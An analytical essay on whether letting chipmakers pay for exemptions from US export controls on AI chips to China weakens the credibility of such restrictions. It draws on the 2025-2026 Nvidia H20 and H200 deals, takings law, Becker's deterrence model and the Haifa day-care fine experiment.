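# What happens to the credibility of AI safety restrictions when firms can buy exemptions

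## What it means to buy an exemption

In August 2025 the United States government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD, a smaller rival, had accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. The government had controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 for national security reasons, so each firm needed an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In January 2026 the government moved to a 25 percent charge on the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

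Taking a share of the revenue does not change the risk an H20 chip poses in a Chinese data centre. If the chip was dangerous before the deal, it was still dangerous afterwards, and if it was harmless, the security case for restricting it was weak to begin with. Either way, other firms and governments saw a security rule waived in return for payment. The effect on that rule and later ones matters beyond chips because some proposals for governing AI rely on frontier AI licensing, under which developers need official approval to train or release the most capable models, and officials who can grant approval can also charge for it.

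### Terms and a test

A *restriction* here is a legal limit on what a firm may make, sell, export or release, justified by security or safety. An *exemption*, or waiver, is official permission for a particular firm or transaction to do what the restriction otherwise forbids. Exemptions are not suspicious in themselves, because the system exists so that officials can examine a buyer and an intended use and allow a shipment they conclude is safe.

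Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a *price*, which someone pays to do something the law permits once they have paid, from a sanction, here called a *penalty*, which is a payment or other burden for doing something that remains forbidden. According to a summary of the article by Living Economics, a firm's costs jump suddenly when it crosses a legal line backed by a penalty, but there is no such jump under a price. A *cost-recovery fee* covers the work of reviewing an application and is the same whether or not the application is approved. A *bribe* is paid to an official, for the official's own benefit, in return for a decision. A *purchasable exemption* is one that a government grants in return for a payment that does not itself reduce the danger.

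In practice these shade into one another, and governments have reasons to prefer some labels to others. Four questions help to sort them.

| Payment | Does it depend on approval? | Does it reduce the danger? | Who receives it? | Is the tariff public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-recovery fee | No | Only by funding the review | The reviewing agency | Yes |
| Penalty | No, there is no approval | Only by discouraging the act | Usually the treasury | Often, as a range or maximum |
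| Bribe | Yes | No | An official | No |
| Spending on required safeguards | Yes | Yes | Whoever supplies the safeguard | The standard may be; the cost varies |
| Purchasable exemption | Yes | No | The treasury, or a cause the government favours | Sometimes |

A firm has bought an exemption when its payment depends on getting approval and does not reduce the danger the restriction addresses. Whether the payment is a sale or a bribe depends on who receives it. The exemption is bought whether or not the price is public, but a public price probably does less harm, since all firms face the same rate instead of each negotiating its own.

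The question about danger has a legal precedent in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The Nollans wanted to rebuild a house by the sea, and the commission would give them a permit only if they let the public walk across their land along the beach. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the public's view of the ocean. The commission could therefore have set a condition that protected the view, such as a lower house, a ban on fences, or a public viewing spot on the Nollans' property. But a path for people already on the beach did nothing for the view. The Court compared the demand to a law that bans shouting fire in a crowded theatre but exempts people who pay $100 to the state treasury. It said such a law would fail even though it restricts speech less than a complete ban, because the unrelated payment changes the ban's purpose.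 The ruling concerns property rights and does not govern export licences, but its reasoning applies well to them.

The chip deal clearly tied approval to payment. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes the president as saying that if he was going to grant the licences, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something". "Us as a country" means the treasury, which makes this a sale and not a bribe. Dong advocates suing over the arrangement, but the quotation is evidence regardless of that position.

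The tariff is a less clear case. An official at the export-licensing bureau told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell out the 15 percent deal. The later 25 percent duty rests on a published presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), but the rate was still negotiated. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports, citing congressional transcripts, that the administration at one point proposed 50 percent, Nvidia's chief executive countered with 15, and he eventually accepted 25.

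### What a sale changes

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, offer a way to describe what happens to a safety limit when a government sells exemptions from it. They use "entitlement" to mean the law's decision about who wins when interests conflict, as when a factory wants to pollute and a neighbour wants clean air. The law must then also determine how to protect the winner.

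Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take or destroy it by paying an amount set by a court or other public body, even if the holder disagrees with the amount. Under *inalienability*, the law forbids the sale even when buyer and seller both want it. One house can come under all three rules, since its owner can sell it, the state can take it for compensation, and the owner cannot legally sell it while drunk.

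The entitlement here is the public's protection from a dangerous product or export. A restriction justified by security normally makes that protection inalienable. Officials can still grant an exemption by licensing a shipment they judge to be safe, but an offer of money is not a reason to grant one. The August 2025 deal put the protection under something close to a property rule, because the government could set its terms or refuse to sell. The 2026 duty looks more like a liability rule, because one rate applies to every eligible chip, although officials still review each application.

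A 25 percent duty on chips is a strange liability rule, however. Under Calabresi and Melamed's rule, the charge estimates what the holder of the entitlement loses. The duty depends on the chip's value and has no evident connection to the harm the chip might do. The money also goes to the wrong party. In simple cases, the person who sells an entitlement is the one who gives something up, but a government that sells exemptions collects the money while its citizens and allies bear the risk.

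Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale, and most of them apply to safety limits. A sale may hurt third parties, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and harms a whole neighbourhood, whose residents are too numerous to organise and pay him not to. The state could tax such sales by the amount of the harm, but if the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, a ban has the same effect without the expense of calculating the tax. Some harms also can't be measured in a way that people would accept as objective. Finally, people may want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. A government that expects to be short of money or under heavy lobbying has a similar reason to put a limit beyond its own control.

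Calabresi and Melamed also make a case for selling exemptions in the same article. Often nobody knows whether an activity is worth more than the damage it does. A charge equal to the damage reveals this, because only those who gain more than the charge will pay it. Bans also make somebody richer, and they warn that a noble reason for a ban can hide a benefit to a favoured group. Selling can also coexist with a strict limit. They suggest making the overall level of pollution inalienable, which amounts to a *hard cap*, a fixed limit on a total quantity that no payment can raise. Firms could then buy and sell rights to pollute beneath the cap.

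### Four hard cases

Companies that want a reactor licence pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review their applications. Under *Payment of fees* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, an applicant owes the application fee whether the commission approves or refuses the application, and even if the applicant withdraws it. For larger reviews, the commission bills by the hour until the review ends, whatever the outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate at $337 an hour, calculated by dividing $788.9 million of budgeted costs by about 2.34 million staff hours. Applicants for advanced reactors pay $154 an hour. The commission also charges for handling exemption requests, and under the eCFR those fees are based on staff time, so the applicant pays for the review of the request.

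The commission must collect $818.8 million in fees for 2026, of which $630.6 million comes from annual charges on firms that already hold licences or are otherwise on its books. Because this money comes from past approvals, it could give the agency a stake in approving applications. But the budget fixes the total first, which weakens the incentive. The commission divides the operating reactors' portion equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each, so a ninety-sixth would mostly lower the bill for the others. The fee passes the test, though more because of how the commission calculates it than because of its name. US export law is stricter, as the U.S. Code (2023) allows no fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Dong argues that the chip payments break this rule.

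When firms routinely budget for a fine, nobody has approved the violation, so in law there is no exemption. Calabresi and Melamed show why the missing approval matters by asking why the law doesn't just charge a robber the value of what he took. Part of the answer is that robbers often escape. But even if the police caught every one, a charge equal to the value would let anybody turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds a "kicker". A firm can treat a fine without a kicker as a price, even though the statute calls it a penalty. Under the test, it still counts as a penalty as long as the authorities can do something more after the firm has paid, such as raise the fine, order the firm to stop or prosecute its managers. If they never do, the fine becomes hard to distinguish from a price.

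**An exemption for a promised investment.** A firm that offers to build a factory if the government lifts a restriction is offering payment in kind, as the Nollans were asked to do when California wanted a beach easement in return for a building permit. Whether the firm is buying an exemption depends on what the restriction is for. A chip plant in Arizona has no effect on how an exported chip is used in a Chinese data centre, so a firm that gets an export licence by promising the plant has bought an exemption. But the same plant directly serves the purpose of a tariff meant to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. The 25 percent duty already has roughly similar carve-outs for chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain, according to Supply Chain Dive. Those carve-outs depend on how the importer will use the chip. A pledge is a less reliable basis for an exemption,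 because the firm gets the exemption now and may never build the factory, and because no published schedule sets how many jobs a firm must create to get a licence.

Suppose a developer may release a model only after paying for stronger security and outside testing. The payment is tied to approval and may be very large, but it is equivalent to the lower house in *Nollan*, so the firm has not bought an exemption. The Court did not settle how closely a condition must fit the danger, because the commission's demand failed even the loosest standard. A workable rule of thumb is to ask whether an official who would never see any of the money would still say yes, given the safeguard. The rule can also be applied to each part of a mixed package, such as the H200 arrangement, which required independent testing of the chips in the United States and also imposed the duty. The duty fails, while the testing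 might conceivably pass, depending on what the testers look for.

### Three effects inside credibility

The *credibility* of a restriction is the extent to which firms, rivals and allies expect the government to apply it as announced. The word covers at least three separate things. *Deterrence* is the effect of an expected penalty on the decision whether to break a rule. *Signaling* is action from which others infer what a government knows, values or intends. *Future compliance* is firms' readiness to obey and prepare for the next restriction.

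Deterrence and the signal a restriction sends can fail separately because they depend on different beliefs, often held by different people. A smuggler cares about the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. If the government sells Nvidia a licence but prosecutes unlicensed exporters as hard as before, neither has changed, so deterrence can survive. The sale may still weaken the signal. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in 2025 that the deal signalled to China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", as Export Compliance Daily reported. That is an opponent's prediction of what foreign governments would conclude, and it could be wrong, but tough penalties for smuggling would not refute it. Deterrence can also fail while the signal holds, if everyone believes that a government means what it says about a danger but the government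 has too few inspectors to catch anybody.

Future compliance also depends on how likely a firm thinks it is to get an exemption next time. Suppose a firm expects a restriction and can redesign its product to comply for $100 million. If the restriction takes effect and the firm hasn't redesigned, it will lose $150 million in sales. If no exemptions are for sale, it redesigns. If it expects an even chance of buying one for $30 million, waiting costs $90 million on average (half of 30 plus half of 150), so it waits. Waiting breaks no law, and the firm may be entirely convinced that the danger is real.

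Regulators can also adjust. In a footnote to *Nollan*, the Supreme Court predicted that a government free to trade its restrictions for unrelated benefits would write stricter ones so that it could waive them, and would end up with less protection than milder, untradeable rules would provide. A firm that expects this will treat the next strict rule as the start of a negotiation.

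## The sale of export licences for AI chips, 2025 to 2026

After 2022 Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the American limits on exports to China, while lobbying for looser limits. In April 2025 the government barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 there too (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Nvidia wrote off its unsold stock. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a press session in May that the write-off was "as big as many semiconductor companies" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025).

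The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Huang announced in Beijing that Washington had approved H20 shipments, and AMD confirmed a similar approval for its MI308, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. The demand for 15 percent came only in August.

This order of events slightly weakens the claim that Nvidia bought its exemption. Officials had apparently decided by July that the H20 could go to China, presumably for reasons other than the money. But in July Nvidia had only a promise, and the licences came with a condition.

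The licences did little for Nvidia's business at first. In October 2025 Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

The H200 was a larger concession. It was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when the president agreed to let it go to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. Huang met the American president a few days before the announcement and told reporters he had "no clue" whether Beijing would accept the chip, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. He did not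 say what the fee was a percentage of. The White House said it would collect the money as a tariff, and by 15 January 2026 a presidential proclamation and a new export rule had put the arrangement into effect.

### How the president and Nvidia settled the rate

The best evidence about the rate comes from Huang, who answered questions under oath from the leaders of two House committees on 1 December 2026. The committees released the transcript three days later, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang had lost his job in November in a scandal involving a company under investigation for chip smuggling, and Nvidia had since reinstated him, according to CBS News's *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026). Reports from mid-November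 therefore name Colette Kress as interim chief executive.

Huang said that the president negotiated personally and chose the final rate of 25 percent himself. Huang had answered an opening demand for 50 percent with an offer of 15 percent, the rate Nvidia had already agreed to pay on the H20.

The proposed rates for the same chip ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and they look like guesses at what the sale was worth to Nvidia. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. A firm with that much to gain will pay a lot for a licence. If Nvidia could sell into all of that market, each ten percentage points on the rate would come to $10 billion a year.

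This is one party's account, and the committee chairmen complained that Huang could not recall basic facts about his own company. But he was specific about the rate, and his account fits the final figure and the president's earlier remarks about wanting to be paid.

Lawmakers also asked about Blackwell, a more advanced generation of Nvidia chips. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent on those. The question was hypothetical, and an executive under oath was unlikely to say he would refuse, but he treated 25 percent as a rate that could carry over to the next restricted product. The president told the New York Post that week that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

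### From a licence fee to an import tariff

Two laws made it hard for the government to charge for a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has read that clause broadly. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that go with a shipment, because every export needs one, and it twice rejected taxes on insurance policies for export voyages. The clause does allow general taxes, such as an income tax, even when they fall on a firm that mostly exports.

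The 15 percent charge of August 2025 conflicted directly with the ban on fees. The government had a stronger defence against a challenge under the Export Clause, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and an H20 could go to China without passing through the United States. Some court decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods that leave the United States, although Dong notes that the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

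Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export H200 chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, switched to case-by-case review, but only for chips exported from the United States (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces the presumption of denial, so an exporter who wants a realistic chance of a licence has to bring the chip to the United States first.

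Once the chip is in the United States, an independent laboratory headquartered in the country must test it there before it can leave. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip.

The proclamation in the Federal Register puts a 25 percent duty on imports of a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial uses and the public sector, along with anything else that the Commerce Secretary finds good for the domestic supply chain. Hardly anything is left except chips on their way to China. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. Otherwise, an exporter could have reclaimed most of the duty when the chip left for China.

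On paper, then, the bureau charges nothing for the licence, and the customs service taxes an import.

| | H20, August 2025 | H200, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15% of revenue from sales in China | 25% of the chip's import value |
| Legal form | An agreement with the firm, which the licences did not spell out | A tariff by proclamation, alongside a published export rule |
| Route | Could go directly from Taiwan to China | Taiwan to the United States to China |
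| When the charge falls due | On sales | On entry to the United States |

The *Nollan* comparison left open whether the testing requirement reduces the danger. The test has some security value, because the laboratory checks that a chip's processing power and memory speed match the application, which stops a firm from shipping a stronger chip on a weaker chip's licence. An official who would never see any of the money might well ask for this check. It is harder to see why that official would require it to be done in America, since a trustworthy laboratory could do the same test in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the chips are tested in America so that the government can collect its 25 percent.

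### Whether the charge is legal

Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, argues that the whole arrangement is illegal. The Congressional Research Service finds each of the main legal questions open. The two agree on most of the facts, and both doubt the tariff's stated purpose.

The tariff is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product when the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. The law clearly allows the president to impose duties. The Supreme Court allowed licence fees under it in 1976, and in February 2026, when the Court ruled that a different law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, it mentioned Section 232 as one that does. But this particular duty may not adjust imports at all. The Secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips,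 yet the tariff exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use and applies to chips that are only passing through the country. The Congressional Research Service says a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows.

The timing further weakens the government's position, because the president announced the 25 percent rate on 8 December, two weeks before he received the Secretary's report recommending a 25 percent tariff. The Federal Register dates his receipt of the report to 22 December.

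Defenders of the tariff can argue that it could in principle apply to a few chips meant for American use, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on trade, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that deference. They can also argue that a firm could avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States, which is what a tariff on imports should encourage. This last argument has some force, since a chip made in Arizona could go to China without incurring the duty. But the H200, the chip that prompted the deal, comes from Taiwan, so the exception does not apply to it.

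The ban on fees raises the narrower question of how broadly to read "in connection with". Dong argues that the duty is the price of using the licensing channel and that the government only moved its collection from the licensing office to customs. The government could reply that the tariff is a separate measure under a separate law. No court seems to have interpreted the ban, so any prediction is uncertain. Dong's reading seems more natural, because the president announced the permission and the payment together as a single deal, and the two legal documents took effect on the same day.

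Routing the H200s through the United States may have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause, because the chips now leave from American soil and the argument that protected the H20 charge no longer applies. The government can still argue that the charge is an import duty rather than an export tax. But the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice, and these chips would probably never enter the country if the export rule did not require it. The government could also defend the charge as a user fee, which the Court allows when the amount roughly matches the services an exporter receives. This resembles a cost-recovery fee, and a charge set as a percentage of a chip's value fits it badly. The administration does not appear to have tried this argument.

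A court may never decide any of this. The chipmakers know most about the sale, but they wanted the licences and have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing them. The only lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service described, as of March 2026, came from two Nvidia shareholders who sought company records, not an end to the arrangement. Dong is more hopeful and lists many parties who could show that the licences harmed them, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and states that lose tax revenue when Nvidia's profits fall. Dong thinks Chinese competitors such as Huawei have perhaps the most straightforward claim, but it would be odd to rely on Huawei to defend American security by suing to keep American chips out of China. Many of the American candidates also buy their chips from Nvidia and may not want a fight.

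### The arguments for and against selling

The administration's first argument is that the H200 is an older chip. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Blackwell and the still newer Rubin have overtaken. The January rule covers only chips at or below roughly the H200's performance that were already on sale in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions should keep China's computing power from exceeding American capability or supply. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. It may ship to China and Macau, in total, no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties can't rent the chips remotely.

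Firms cannot pay to raise the limit of one half, so it partly resembles a hard cap. But the permitted amount grows with American sales, so the rule limits China's share without capping the total.

The administration also argues that China should stay dependent on American technology. On this view, Chinese companies will develop AI with or without Nvidia, and the only question is whose hardware they use. Huang said in May 2025 that if Chinese researchers don't have enough Nvidia chips, "they will use their own" (Fortune, 2025). He still says that restrictions could help Huawei build up a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). When the rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen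 the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau press release.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the president said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Huang testified that the president saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

The case for dependence conflicts with the case for revenue. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American chips, the government should want Nvidia to sell as many as the security conditions allow, but a 25 percent charge makes the chips more expensive or less profitable. A defender could plausibly answer that demand is so strong that the charge would reduce sales only slightly. Dong, a critic of the policy, thinks Chinese buyers would almost certainly pay an extra 15 or 25 percent, and Nvidia warned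 that it might have to absorb some or all of the H20 charge. In either case the chips could still sell, and the Treasury would take a share of the gains. But this justifies the charge only as a tax on a profitable trade, not as a security measure.

Critics from both parties make two separate complaints. One is that the chips should not go to China at any price, an objection that would apply equally if the licences were free. Dario Amodei, who leads the AI developer Anthropic, says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. The two Republican chairmen who questioned Huang warned of the danger that Nvidia's chips could pose in the wrong hands. Neither Amodei nor Huang is neutral, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who want the chips and Huang's company sells them.

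Other critics object to the payment itself. When the 15 percent deal became public, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that the country should not be "gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Huang's interview that the administration had put national security "up for sale". Dong makes the objection most carefully, arguing that officials should decide whether to export the chips on the merits, and that a payment gives them an unrelated reason to approve. Someone who thinks the H200 is harmless could accept this objection, and it is the one that bears on the credibility of restrictions.

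At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of the hearing concerned smuggling, which is a different failure from a licensed sale.

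### Chips licensed, chips shipped

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that firms had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Nearly 580,000 of these were H200s, according to Cameron. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

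The bureau had approved only about a quarter of what the firms requested, so willingness to pay did not guarantee a licence, though some of the rest may still have been pending. But Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, which seems to weaken the claim that officials were screening out dangerous buyers. Some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences were approved, so in those cases the licensing officers did not overlook an existing designation.

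Far fewer chips were shipped than approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the released records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far. Sales then picked up, and almost all of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October came after that testimony. At that pace Nvidia would have sold nearly $10 billion a year, about a tenth of the market that Huang described. The duty on the quarter's sales would have been about $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price.

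Beijing was one of the main obstacles to H200 sales in China. When the January rule came out, the White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China later restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

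The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high, or some of them reached Hong Kong another way. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say with much confidence how many licensed chips are running in Chinese data centres.

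On 16 November 2026 the government issued tighter export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The next day Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left those sales out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also announced a board committee that day to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

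The halt came when Beijing was holding up imports, Washington had just changed its rules, Congress was investigating and Nvidia had lost its chief executive the week before. Any of these could explain it, so the halt alone doesn't show that Nvidia had lost faith in an exemption it had paid for. Huang's return a week or so later makes the halt even harder to interpret. The president took some credit for that return, saying in an interview that "we have to protect our geniuses", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

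The sale's effect on the restriction is hard to measure. Few chips have been delivered, most of them recently, so there has been little chance to see whether they helped China's military or its AI developers. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the government also banned one chip, allowed it again, put a price on it, allowed a stronger chip at a higher price and then tightened the rules. If firms now take export controls less seriously, these reversals might have caused that even without any payments.

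Isolating the effect of the payment would require comparing the same licence with and without a charge. The H20 chip comes closest to allowing this comparison, because the government promised approval in July 2025 and set a price in August. But those few weeks were too short to show whether firms or foreign governments would have behaved differently if the licences had stayed free.

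## Deterrence when a penalty becomes a price

The chip sales can't yet show whether firms become more willing to break a rule once the government sells exemptions from it. But economists have long had a standard model of when penalties deter, and day-care centres in Israel and carmakers in the United States have provided tests of parts of it.

### When it pays to break a rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view offenders don't have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. A firm that cares only about its average profit will obey a restriction when

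gain from breaking it < probability of the penalty × size of the penalty.

Becker's probability is the chance of conviction, which is lower than the chance that somebody notices the violation, because officials may know about it and do nothing. He also cited estimates for seven major felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect on crime than the severity of the punishment.

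Suppose a firm would earn 100 by breaking a restriction, the authorities punish half of all violations, and the penalty is 300. The expected penalty is 150, more than the gain, so the firm obeys. If the government then offers exemptions for 60, the firm buys one and keeps 40. It now does what the restriction exists to prevent, even though the penalty and the share of violations punished haven't changed.

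Strictly speaking, deterrence has not failed here, since the firm has broken no rule. It fails if the firm can also buy the exemption for 60 after getting caught. Breaking the rule then costs the firm only 30 on average, because it gets caught half the time.

| What the firm does | Average cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule, with no exemption for sale | 150 | −50 |
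| Buys an exemption in advance | 60 | 40 |
| Breaks the rule and buys an exemption only if caught | 30 | 70 |

The firm does best by breaking the rule and risking detection. The government collects half as much as it would by selling exemptions in advance, and it detects only half of the activity it is trying to control.

Charging more for late exemptions would help. In this example, a late exemption would have to cost more than 120 for the firm to prefer buying in advance. But the surcharge has to grow as detection gets worse. If the authorities caught only one violation in ten, the late price would have to exceed 600, and a firm would rather pay the 300 penalty.

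Firms rarely know that a late exemption will be available. If the firm in the example cannot buy an exemption in advance, it will obey the rule as long as it thinks the chance of a late one is below about 42 percent. If it can buy one in advance for 60, it will prefer to break the rule first only if it thinks that chance is above 75 percent. Selling exemptions in advance therefore gives firms some reason to stay within the law, and it probably damages deterrence less than forgiving violations cheaply afterwards.

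Becker wrote that "a fine can be considered the price of an offense," and he saw a jail term as a price too, measured in time. If catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm they do, and anyone who gained more than that from an offence could commit it and pay the fine. If catching them is expensive, the fine should cover that cost too.

Cooter objected that these economists miss the point of forbidding something, since some misbehaviour should not be available to anyone willing to pay. He also argued that people respond differently to prices and to penalties. According to the summary of his article in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 round-up of academic papers, a typical penalty is more than large enough to deter most people. A slightly smaller fine or slightly fewer inspections would therefore change few people's minds, but people do respond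 when the law changes what it forbids. Buyers who face a price weigh a little more of the activity against a little more money, so a modest change in the price affects many of them.

The firm in the example behaves as Cooter predicted. If the government cuts the penalty by a fifth, to 240, the expected penalty falls to 120 and the firm still obeys. Once exemptions are for sale, the exact price matters much more, because the firm will buy at 60 or 90 but not at 110.

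A government that starts selling exemptions therefore has a harder job, because it must set the right price rather than just a large enough penalty. Cooter advised using penalties when officials know how much of an activity is acceptable but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the right amount of the activity. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the harm done by one more H200 in a Chinese data centre, so by this test a security restriction on chips should be enforced with a penalty rather than a tariff.

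### Late parents in Haifa

In Becker's model, a new penalty should make an offence less common or, at worst, have no effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where a new penalty made the offence more common.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then they had six randomly chosen centres post a notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The fine was worth less than three dollars, and the monthly fee was about $380. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

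| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not come down when the fine went away.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data don't show which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often, and for all they knew the centre might expel the child. Once they saw the notice of the fine, they could infer that the owner would do nothing more than charge them 10 shekels. They came late more often over the next few weeks and found that nothing worse happened. They still knew this after the centre cancelled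 the fine, so they kept coming late.

The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's waiting. Before the notice went up they saw it as a favour, and most people try not to abuse a favour. Afterwards they saw it as a service they were buying, and they bought as much as they wanted. This explains the increase well, but it explains the last four weeks less well, because the service was free again and the old restraint should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

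The experiment was small. The researchers excluded two more centres because their records were incomplete, and they recorded lateness for only four weeks after the fine ended. The fine was less than a seventh of a parking ticket, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

Later attempts to find the same effect have found the opposite. In 2020 researchers ran online surveys that presented people with the day-care problem and a similar one about income tax. In both, respondents complied more when they faced a fine and went back to their earlier behaviour when it ended, and the researchers found very little evidence that fines displaced moral motives. People who answer a survey don't have to leave work early to fetch a child, so this does not refute the original result, but it makes that result look less general.

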